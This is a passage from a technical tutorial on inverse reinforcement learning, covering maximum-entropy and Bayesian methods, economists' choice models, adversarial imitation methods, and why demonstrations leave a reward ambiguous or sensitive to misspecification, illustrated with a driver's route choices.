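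To find this distribution, let $f_\zeta$ be the features added up along a path $\zeta$, and $\tilde f$ the expert's average. The task is to maximise the entropy subject to $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta = \tilde f$ and $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)=1$. With a multiplier $\theta$ for the features and $\eta$ for the total probability, setting the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta\cdot f_\zeta + \eta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\zeta|\theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

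where $Z(\theta)=\sum_\zeta e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisily rational formula, applied to whole paths, and the multipliers $\theta$ are the reward weights.

The best weights make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log probability of a demonstration is

$$L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta).$$

The derivative of the first term is $\tilde f$. For the second term,

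$$\nabla\log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_\zeta f_\zeta\, e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta} = \sum_\zeta P(\zeta|\theta)\,f_\zeta,$$

which is the model's average features. The gradient is therefore the expert's average features minus the model's:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta|\theta)\,f_\zeta.$$

A feature's weight rises when the expert's paths contain more of it than the model's do, and falls when they contain less. The weights stop changing when the feature averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also applies here. When each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, the likelihood has no suboptimal local maxima where the search could get stuck.

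### Fitting the driver's routes

Over her 1,000 trips, the driver averages 8.642 minutes and 0.679 muddy stretches per trip. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third, so its averages are 8 minutes and 1 muddy stretch. The first gradient is the driver's averages minus the model's, or (0.642, −0.321). The table shows the fit when each step adds a tenth of the gradient to the weights.

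| Steps taken | Weight on minutes | Weight on mud | Model's minutes | Model's muddy stretches | Share of trips on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.000 | 1.000 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 0.064 | −0.032 | 8.213 | 0.893 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 0.107 | −0.054 | 8.353 | 0.824 | 42.5% |
| 10 | 0.195 | −0.098 | 8.626 | 0.687 | 50.2% |
| Driver's data | | | 8.642 | 0.679 | 50.7% |

The weights converge to about (0.2, −0.1), which gives routes A, B and C rewards of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The resulting probabilities are 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, the same as those that generated her trips. The fit therefore predicts which of these routes she will take almost as well as possible. But it gives minutes a positive weight, as if she liked long journeys, when each minute actually reduces her reward by 0.5. On these three routes, every muddy stretch she avoids takes exactly two more minutes, so we can't determine the two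 weights separately from these trips.

### Why the reward and the policy take turns

A program can list every path when there are only three routes, but the number of paths in a road network grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues therefore compute the model's average features without listing the paths. A backward pass from the destination finds, for each road segment, the total weight of all paths from there to the destination. The ratios between these weights give the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the origin then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each segment.

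The backward pass finds a policy for the current reward, and the gradient step then changes the reward, so the program has to compute a new policy before the next step. Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning alternate in this way because they evaluate a reward by the behaviour it would produce. This takes a lot of computation, since each small change to the reward requires solving the task again, at least approximately. The demonstrations stay the same throughout, unlike in methods that collect new human data as the policy improves.

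Random outcomes complicate the formula for paths. If the model weights each path by its reward, it can favour paths that depend on good luck, as though the driver could control the traffic lights. Ziebart and colleagues assume that randomness has little effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for road maps. Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains a version that avoids the problem by counting only the entropy of the driver's choices, given what has happened so far.

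### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They split the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and they described each route with 22 features based on its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The model learned one set of feature weights for all the drivers. To save time, the program compared each trip only with other reasonably good routes.

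Given the start and end of a test trip, each model had to predict the route.

| Model | Distance shared with actual route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action by action | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, cheapest route under its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
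| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

In the maximum-margin model, the weights are fitted to make the demonstrated routes clearly better than all others, which works badly when drivers make mistakes. In the action-by-action model, the driver chooses each turn with probability proportional to the exponential of the value of the best route after it.

Maximum entropy scored best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. Its lead over the closest rival in shared distance is only about one percentage point, but it gives the actual routes almost three times as much probability on average. The probabilities also have other uses, such as inferring a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, because a taxi heading west is probably not going to the east side. The test only covers forecasts in the city where the drivers were already driving, so it doesn't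 establish that the weights measure what they care about.

The two probability models can assign different probabilities to equally good paths. Suppose three equally good paths lead to a destination, and two of them share their first turn. Maximum entropy gives each path a third of the probability. The action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at each fork, so the separate path gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues count this as a defect, because they think equally good paths should be equally likely. That isn't always obvious, because a driver may well treat the two paths that share a turn as one option if they differ only in which side of a car park they pass.

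### A distribution over rewards

All these methods return a single set of weights, or a few. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2007, compute how plausible each possible reward is. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that reflects what the observer believed beforehand, and update it with the expert's actions:

$$P(R\,|\,\text{data}) \propto P(R)\,\exp\Big(\alpha\sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)\Big).$$

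Here $Q^*$ is the value of taking an action and then behaving optimally, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the expert chooses good actions. This is the action-by-action model from the taxi test.

The prior can add information that the demonstrations don't contain. The driver's hidden weights and the fitted (0.2, −0.1) make her trips equally probable, so the data can't distinguish between them. A prior that assigns zero probability to people enjoying extra minutes in traffic would rule out the fitted weights. In planning tasks, a prior can favour rewards that are high in a few goal states and low elsewhere. Ng and Russell's linear programme is a special case, in which the expert is optimal, the prior favours rewards near zero, and the method returns only the most probable reward.

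No formula gives this distribution directly, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, keeps one reward and its optimal policy at a time. It proposes a small change to the reward and checks whether the policy is still optimal. If not, it updates the policy, which usually takes only a few steps. It then accepts the change with a probability that depends on how plausible the new reward is relative to the old one. After many repetitions, the rewards it has visited are approximately a sample from the distribution.

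One can act on the result by optimising the average of the plausible rewards. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over the plausible rewards equals its value under their average. However, averaging can hide serious disagreement. If half of the plausible rewards assign a state +1 and half assign it −1, the average is 0 and the policy treats the state as harmless.

On randomly generated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's. But sampling is slow, because each proposed reward requires computing the values of optimal behaviour under it. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that samples the values first and then calculates the reward from them, which is much easier. This method scales better than PolicyWalk and handles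 continuous states.

### The same model in economics

Economists call their version of the problem dynamic discrete choice. They model the driver's private information, such as the tractor on the road, as a random shock added to the reward $r(s,a)$ of each action, and she takes the action with the highest total. The maximum-entropy model replaces the shocks with a bonus equal to the entropy of her choices, so she deliberately randomizes her actions.

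Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that these two drivers behave identically. Take a single state in which the actions have values $Q(a)$. The driver with the entropy bonus chooses probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_aQ(a) - \sum_a q_a\log q_a$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier to make the probabilities add up to 1, gives $q_a \propto e^{Q(a)}$, and the maximum itself is $\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. For the driver with shocks, suppose that the shocks are independent, average zero and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail. The chance that action $a$ has the highest total is then also proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$, and the average of the highest total is also $\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$. Over many steps, both drivers' values therefore satisfy

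$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}.$$

This equation has only one solution, so the same reward produces the same behaviour in both models.

The models still lead to different advice. For the invented driver, $\log(e^{-5}+e^{-5.5}+e^{-6})$ is −4.32. In the economists' model, this is her average reward per morning, including the shocks, and sending her down route A every day would reduce it to −5. If her trips on B and C are mistakes, sending her down A every day would help her. Rawat and Rust side with the economists about people in general, since they see no clear reason why anyone should value randomness for its own sake.

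### Classification and regression instead of repeated solving

In the 1980s, John Rust developed a method for estimating such models that also alternates between two steps. An outer search proposes weights, and an inner loop solves the equation for $Q$ for each proposal. Economists have since found ways to avoid the inner loop, starting with Hotz and Miller in 1993, who estimated the choice probabilities directly from the data before looking for a reward.

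The shared equation shows why this works. Write $V(s)$ for $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The choice probabilities then satisfy $\log\pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, so a good estimate of the policy already contains the differences between the values. To fix their level, suppose that the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action $a_0$, is known to be zero. This gives

$$V(s) = \gamma\,E[V(s')\,|\,s,a_0] - \log\pi(a_0|s).$$

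A program can now work in stages. It first trains a classifier by behaviour cloning. It then finds $V$ by repeated regression, each time predicting the next state's value from the current state and putting the result back into the equation. A final regression predicts the next state's value for every action, and the reward is

$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\,E[V(s')\,|\,s,a].$$

The program never has to find the best policy for a trial reward. Classification is enough for the driver, who makes only one choice. If route A is the anchor, B gets $\log(307/507)$, or −0.50, and C gets $\log(186/507)$, or −1.00, which are the true differences from A.

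This approach depends heavily on the anchor being right and on having enough data about rare actions, whose log probabilities are hard to estimate. With neural networks, a program that measures the error in the equation using one recorded next state at a time also counts the ordinary variation between next states as error, which biases it towards values that are too flat. The estimator that Kang and co-workers published in 2025 minimises a classification loss and a regression loss together and corrects for this bias. Rawat and Rust also report that a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray avoids the inner loop and makes estimation up to a thousand times faster.

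### Adversarial methods

A robot that works from camera images has far too many states for a backward pass, and nobody can list the right features for it in advance. Finn, Levine and Abbeel's guided cost learning, from 2016, uses a neural network as the reward and estimates $Z$ from sample runs. High-reward runs matter most to this estimate, so the method trains a policy on the current reward and samples runs from it. It then corrects for how often the policy produces each kind of run. The gradient has the same form as before, raising the reward of the expert's behaviour and lowering that of the policy's. Such methods are called adversarial because training the policy raises the reward it gets, while training the reward network lowers it, until the policy's behaviour matches the expert's.

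GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which Ho and Ermon introduced in the same year, replaces the reward with a classifier. The classifier learns to estimate the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state and action came from the expert and not from the policy, and the policy earns reward for looking like the expert. If $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the policy produce a state and action, the best classifier is

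$$D = \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}.$$

Suppose this last quantity is the reward. When a policy takes the driver's three routes, A, B and C, equally often, their rewards are 0.42, −0.08 and −0.58. If training overshoots and the policy takes A on 70% of mornings, the reward for A falls to −0.32, even though A is the driver's favourite. Once the policy takes each route as often as she does, all three rewards are zero.

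GAIL therefore produces a policy but no reusable reward. During training, its reward only measures where the current policy differs from the expert. By the end, the classifier gives every state and action the same reward, so a new policy trained on it would learn nothing.

Fu, Luo and Levine designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to retain a reward. It builds the policy's own probabilities into the classifier, $D = e^{f}/(e^{f}+\pi(a|s))$, so that the learned function $f$ doesn't have to become constant. When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is one half and $f$ equals $\log\pi(a|s)$, which measures how good an action is compared with the alternatives but still isn't the reward. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward for the state and a term for the change in value from one state to the next. Fu and colleagues proved that this recovers the reward up to a constant when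 the reward depends only on the state and the transitions are deterministic and sufficiently interconnected.

Adversarial training can be unstable because two networks keep changing in response to each other. IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains only one network, for $Q$. The policy follows from it as $\pi(a|s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma E[V(s')|s,a]$. For a sufficiently large set of expert data, the method maximises

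$$E_{\text{expert}}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big] - (1-\gamma)\,E\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

minus a penalty on large implied rewards, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Without the penalty, the values of successive states cancel and leave the average of $\log\pi(a|s)$, which is the objective of behaviour cloning. The penalty is what makes the program take account of where actions lead. IQ-Learn can learn from recordings alone, without running the policy, but its reward depends on the transitions in those recordings.

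### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what the reward is for and how large the task is.

| Method | Where it fits | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | Small tasks with a known, optimal policy | No allowance for mistakes |
| Feature matching | Performing as well as the expert when the features are known | Repeated reinforcement learning, and weights that may be wrong |
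| Maximum entropy | Forecasting imperfect people on a known map or in a known simulator | Solving the task again for each new reward |
| Bayesian inference | Small tasks with useful prior knowledge, or where uncertainty matters | Slow sampling |
| Classification and regression | Large sets of recorded choices with a credible anchor action | Errors in the anchor and in rare choices |
| GAIL | Copying complex behaviour in a simulator | No reward at the end |
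| AIRL | Complex tasks where the reward will be used again | Unstable training and strict conditions for recovering the reward |
| IQ-Learn | Complex tasks where running the policy is costly or dangerous | A reward tied to the recorded transitions |

Behaviour cloning is a sensible first choice for someone who only wants a copy of the expert, with GAIL or IQ-Learn as alternatives if the clone drifts into unfamiliar situations. For forecasting behaviour in familiar conditions, maximum entropy is a good default if the task is small enough to solve repeatedly, and the classification approach is a good option for larger tasks. GAIL is unsuitable for training a new system on the reward, especially in a different environment. For that purpose, Bayesian inference is worth the computation on a small task, because an engineer can see which rewards remain plausible before optimising any of them.

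## Why demonstrations leave the reward undetermined

The maximum-entropy model predicted the invented driver's trips almost perfectly, yet it gave minutes the wrong sign. A million more trips on the same three routes wouldn't have corrected it, because many rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour. This ambiguity remains even if the observer is right about how people choose. Every method also assumes a behaviour model (a rule linking a person's reward to what they do), which real people may not follow. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treats the ambiguity and a wrong behaviour model as separate problems, and calls the second misspecification.

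Both matter mainly to someone who wants to know what the person is after, or who plans to use the reward somewhere new.

### Rewards with identical behaviour

An expert who always acts optimally reveals very little about the reward, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. These include zero everywhere, any positive multiple of the true reward, and a reward of 1 for whichever action the expert takes in each state and 0 for all others. A system trained on the last of these could only copy the expert.

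The driver's mistakes help narrow down her reward. Her uneven mix of routes rules out a zero reward, which would make her take all three equally often. Doubling her reward would raise route A's share of her trips from 51% to 67%. The scale of the reward still depends on how much noise we assume in her choices, because doubling both the reward and the noise leaves the mix of routes unchanged.

Another change to the reward is much harder to detect. Let the reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well, and choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping replaces the reward $r$ with

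$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Entering a state earns a bonus, and leaving it incurs a charge that cancels the bonus after discounting. Over a whole run, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

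Suppose a commuter drives from home to a bridge, and from the bridge to her office. She gets a reward of 10 for the second leg and none for the first, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the bridge has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0, the shaped reward is 4.5 for the first leg and 5 for the second. Her return from home is 9 under both rewards, so nobody could tell by watching her whether she likes reaching the bridge.

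The shaped reward becomes dangerous if an algorithm stores it as $r(s,a)$, without the next state, because the 4.5 is then attached to setting off for the bridge. If a flood closes the road and every attempt ends back at home, each attempt still earns 4.5 with no later penalty. Setting off forever gives a discounted return of 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45, so a system trained on this reward would keep setting off and never take the detour to the office.

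### What a second environment adds

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* describes every reward that could produce the observed policy when the person follows the maximum-entropy model, with its bonus for randomness. If the bonus has a weight of 1, these are the rewards given by the economists' formula, $r(s,a) = \log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,E[v(s')\,|\,s,a]$. The economists' anchor action determines the value function $v$. Without an anchor, $v$ can be any function of the state, and each choice of $v$ gives a different reward.

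Counting the unknowns also shows that demonstrations leave the reward undetermined. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 rewards to find, one for each state-action pair. The policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each state. An action may be attractive because of what it earns now or because of where it leads, and the policy reflects only the total.

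Now suppose that an observer also sees the person act on the same reward with a different discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ or different transitions. If two rewards both explain the behaviour in both settings, then their value functions differ by some $w$ in the first setting and some $\tilde w$ in the second, and

$$w(s) - \gamma E[w(s')|s,a] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \tilde E[\tilde w(s')|s,a]$$

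for every state and action, where $\tilde E$ is the average under the second setting's transitions. In the example this gives 500 equations for 200 unknowns. If the two settings are different enough, every solution has a constant $w$ or a constant $\tilde w$, and the two rewards then differ only by a constant, which is harmless. For the commuter, a single flood would be informative, because someone who only wanted to get to work wouldn't keep setting off for a closed bridge.

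The theorem requires the reward to be the same in both settings, which makes the version with two discount factors hard to use on people. Nobody can adjust a person's patience, and two people who differ in patience may well want different things. Changing the roads is more realistic. If no reward fits both settings, and sampling error can't explain the mismatch, then either the reward changed or the behaviour model is wrong.

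Watching an agent face a deadline can sometimes replace watching it in a second environment. On the last step only the immediate reward matters, while earlier choices also depend on what comes later, so an observer who sees both can separate the immediate reward from the value of later steps. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from 2021, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this to work when each action has only one possible outcome, and efficient algorithms to check whether a task meets them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch extended the result to actions with uncertain outcomes.

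They also tightened the conditions under which AIRL, the adversarial method that splits its learned function in two, can recover a reward that depends only on the state. On some readings, the original requirement that states be sufficiently interconnected isn't enough. If only one action is available, the person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, however interconnected the states are.

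### The driver in a new town

The driver's two weights show the same ambiguity. Her three routes lie on a straight line, since minutes equal 10 minus twice the mud. With weights $w_1$ on minutes and $w_2$ on mud, a route's reward is

$$10w_1 + (w_2 - 2w_1)\times\text{mud}.$$

The first term is the same for all three routes, so it does not affect her choice. Her trips therefore determine only $w_2 - 2w_1$, which is −0.5 for both her hidden weights and the fitted ones. Any pair with $w_2 = 2w_1 - 0.5$ fits equally well.

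She then moves to a town with two routes that are not on this line. D takes 12 minutes and has no mud, and E takes 5 minutes and has two muddy stretches.

| Weight on minutes | Weight on mud | Reward of D | Reward of E | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (fitted) | −0.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 | D |
| −0.2 | −0.9 | −2.4 | −2.8 | D |
| −0.5 (hidden) | −1.5 | −6.0 | −5.5 | E |
| −1.0 | −2.5 | −12.0 | −10.0 | E |

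A system that optimised the fitted reward would send her down D every morning, although she prefers E. The fit also predicts that she will take E on 17% of mornings, but she takes it on 62%.

A prior that rules out enjoying traffic doesn't settle the choice, because E is better only if the weight on minutes is below −1/3. The trips don't affect which weights are more plausible along the line of equally good fits, so even a million trips would leave the observer's beliefs about that unchanged. A prior based on good evidence, such as how other drivers trade time against mud, could be very useful, but one chosen for mathematical convenience would determine the route just as firmly.

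Watching her choose between D and E in the new town provides enough information to determine both weights. Her choices there give the value of $7w_1 - 2w_2$, which combined with the first result gives $w_1 = -0.5$ and $w_2 = -1.5$. After 1,000 trips in each town, the typical error in the weight on minutes is about 0.04.

Some new towns are less helpful. Suppose the two routes take 10 minutes with no mud and 7.9 minutes with one muddy stretch, which puts them almost on the old line. In principle her trips still determine both weights, but 1,000 trips in each town now leave a typical error of about 0.8, which is larger than the weight itself. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that two environments can satisfy the theorem and still be so similar that small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward.

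### Choosing what to watch

An observer who can pick the tasks should therefore pick them carefully. Suppose the driver never makes mistakes, so each choice shows only which option she prefers. The observer could offer her a clean route and a route that is five minutes faster but has one muddy stretch. She would accept up to three extra minutes to avoid the mud, so she takes the muddy route. If the observer then reduces the saving to 2.5 minutes, she takes the clean route. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices narrow an initial range of ten minutes to less than a second. The choices show how she trades minutes against mud, but not how strongly she feels about either.

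Amin, Jiang and Singh studied repeated inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner sees the same person act in a series of tasks. Cao and colleagues report that this work showed the learner can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant, if the tasks are suitably chosen.

When the expert is noisy, the learner has to consider how much each demonstration is likely to reveal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can choose among a fixed set of environments, as in a robotics lab where changing an object's friction costs less than hiring a skilled operator. The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then asks for demonstrations wherever they would add most to what it already has. It needs more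 than one environment because of shaping: some changes to the reward have no effect on behaviour in a given environment, so more demonstrations there can't reveal them.

After $n$ rounds, the loss from using the inferred reward falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ across the whole set of environments, regardless of its size. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to infer an equally transferable reward. In environments outside the set, some error may remain no matter how many rounds are run. The method also requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner must know how noisy the expert is. The method therefore suits a laboratory robot far better than a record of somebody's life, where the observer can't choose the situations or list the features.

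### Why simplicity can't separate values from biases

All these remedies assume that the driver is noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

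Any reward is compatible with the observed policy, because some planner would turn that reward into that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever policy a system adopts on the person's behalf, under some possible reward it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Absurd pairs of planner and reward are among the simplest that fit the observed behavior, so choosing the simplest pair, as scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits, doesn't identify the person's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. In one absurd pair, the person wants nothing and has a planner that outputs the observed policy regardless of the reward. In another, the person gets a reward for exactly the actions she takes and always chooses the largest immediate reward.

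Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than one for the policy. Each absurd pair needs only the policy and a few extra lines, so its length is close to the minimum. The true pair also has to contain the details of the person's biases. For example, experimenters found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change what people will pay for goods. A correct planner has to reproduce this effect, including that it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from examples for the claim about the true pair, and call it a conjecture.

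They also show that reversing both parts adds almost no complexity. The reversed driver enjoys both minutes and mud, and takes worse routes more often than better ones. She makes the same trips as the original driver on A, B, C, D and E, and in every other town, so no variety of environments would distinguish the two.

Few people would take this perverse driver seriously. We can exclude her with the modest assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't derive this assumption from the behaviour. They call such assumptions normative, and they are fairly hopeful about them because people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Their result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair has the shortest program. The argument shows that an observer needs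 some assumption about rationality, but it gives little reason to think that a good one can't be found in ordinary cases.

Rewards are harder to infer from demonstrations when people disagree about what is rational. Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Their answers differed on what a rational person would do, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. An algorithm that took its assumptions about rationality from these people would infer different rewards depending on whom it asked and when.

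### Systematic mistakes and missing facts

Noisy rationality allows for random errors, but many human errors are systematic. Suppose a student has nine days to write a report. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1 that day, and the finished report gives her a reward of 10 on the day after the deadline. She discounts hyperbolically, so a reward $k$ days away feels like $1/(1+k)$ of its full value. Doing the work today feels like −1, while doing it tomorrow feels like only −1/2, so she prefers to wait. This repeats every day until the last, when she can no longer wait. She then writes the report, because the reward of 10 is one day away and feels like 5, which outweighs the −1.

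A perfectly rational student who cared about the report and saw even a slight advantage in finishing early would write it on the first day. If the student waits eight days, an observer who assumes she is rational would therefore conclude that she doesn't care. Evans and co-workers, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, addressed this by inferring preferences together with specific biases such as hyperbolic discounting, but this approach works only for the biases included in the model.

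Addiction is a harder case. A smoker may value smoking, or he may not value it but be addicted. Both theories predict that he will buy cigarettes, pay more when the price goes up and go out in the rain to smoke. One could insist that he does prefer to smoke and is mistaken about his own preferences. More observations of his smoking won't settle that dispute, because it is partly about whether a helpful machine should go by what he does or by what he would endorse.

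Sometimes a person's decisions look wrong only because the records omit information the person used. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, standard methods infer that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors are nearly optimal. They fit one reward to all the cases, then look for the smallest case-by-case adjustments that would make the recorded decisions look optimal. Large adjustments suggest that something important is missing from the data. The method can't recover the missing information, and it would wrongly attribute the errors of less reliable doctors to missing data.

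People also change as they practise. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, compared simulated demonstrators who were still learning with ones whose policies were fixed. In one example, a person presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana at random, so a fixed policy reveals nothing about which fruit she prefers. A learner tends to repeat whatever she did before getting the fruit she likes, which reveals her preference. But the observer has to know she is learning. On a small grid with 25 possible rewards, observers who wrongly assumed a fixed policy gave the true reward a final probability only slightly above the initial 4%. Observers who knew she was learning usually did well, even if they had some details of the learning wrong.

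### How far a small error can spread

No behaviour model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this is not guaranteed in general. They measure the difference between two rewards by how differently those rewards rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1.

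Their result about small errors in the observed policy covers every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including noisy rationality. If a reward makes all policies equally good, adding a tiny preference for or against route A gives two rewards that rank the routes in opposite orders but produce almost the same behaviour. A slight error in the estimated policy can therefore reverse the inferred ranking. In this worst case, the person's behaviour hardly depends on her preferences. A mistake about her ranking does little harm if she barely cares which route she takes, but she may instead care a great deal and choose badly, in which case the mistake matters more.

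Any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a reward that is nearly unrelated to the true one, with a distance of 0.5 or more. Suppose the commuter always goes to work and her real discount factor is 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9 and infers a shaped reward that gives the bridge a potential of 1,000. At 0.9 this reward explains her behaviour perfectly. At 0.89 the bonus of 900 for reaching the bridge exceeds the discounted charge of 890 for leaving it, so each trip there and back home gains 10. A system that used this reward with her real discount factor would drive to the bridge and back forever, for a return of about 48, instead of going to work for 18.9. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the transitions. Errors in the assumed amount of noise don't change the ranking, because they only rescale the reward.

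These theorems rule out a guarantee for every reward that fits the demonstrations. They don't show that an algorithm will typically choose a terrible reward, and an algorithm that penalises large rewards is unlikely to choose a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results, provided that the true reward is still among them. Villin and colleagues' analysis gives this some support. They allow only bounded, weighted sums of known features, and find that a wrong assumption about the expert adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. They measure the loss in return, while Skalse and Abate compare how rewards rank all policies. Still, much of the fragility seems to come from allowing any reward at all.

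### Learned biases, sets of rewards and narrower aims

Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions that researchers can improve a behaviour model by adding known biases by hand or by learning the model from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead skips the behaviour model and trains a network to predict the reward from behaviour, using examples for which the reward is already known. The network can then infer rewards from clumsy attempts or even gestures, as long as the training examples include similar ones. With enough data and a suitable network, the predictions approach the best that anyone could make from the behaviour.

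Somebody has to supply the known rewards, though. Researchers can assign people goals in a laboratory, and Schwarzer and colleagues simulated both the robot tasks and the people's mistakes in their experiments. But someone would have to label examples of the driver's private trade-off between time and mud, or the smoker's view of his habit, and the labels would bring in the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say are unavoidable. People may also make different mistakes when pursuing an assigned goal than when pursuing their own.

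Another approach assumes less and accepts a set of rewards as the answer. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, need only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return, and they keep every reward consistent with all the limits. Let $c$ be the change in reward from taking B instead of A, or C instead of B. For the driver, $c$ is −0.5. If an observer knows only that her average is within 0.4 of the best, $c$ can be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.30, so even C might be the best route. If a second driver with the same tastes takes A on 90% of mornings and B on the rest, and has a limit of 0.05, the range shrinks to between −0.50 and 0.03.

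Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set. They also prove that the set can narrow to rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy, provided the demonstrators fail in sufficiently varied ways and the limits are nearly tight. A limit that is too strict may exclude the true reward. Rewards that make everything equally good, like $c = 0$ here, can also remain in the set, so the method needs a further rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

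Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that choice by aiming only for a policy that does the task acceptably. They collect rewards under which the expert does well, then train one policy against an opponent that repeatedly searches the collection for the reward under which the policy falls furthest short. In the new town, suppose the weight on minutes could be between −1 and 0. Choosing D could fall short by as much as 2, and choosing E by at most 1, so a cautious system would choose E. If the range were −0.5 to 0.2, it would choose D. The method reduces the harm from picking one wrong reward, but the result still depends on which rewards are in the collection.

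Zhou and Li's guarantees require that some policy does reasonably well under every reward in the collection. They expect their conditions to hold more easily for tasks with a clear success or failure, such as reaching a place without hitting anything. Their method did better than standard imitation methods on complex tasks and in changed environments. It may be enough for a robot that has to reach a shelf, but it is less suited to tasks that require making trade-offs as a particular person would, because whether a result is acceptable then depends on the uncertain weights.

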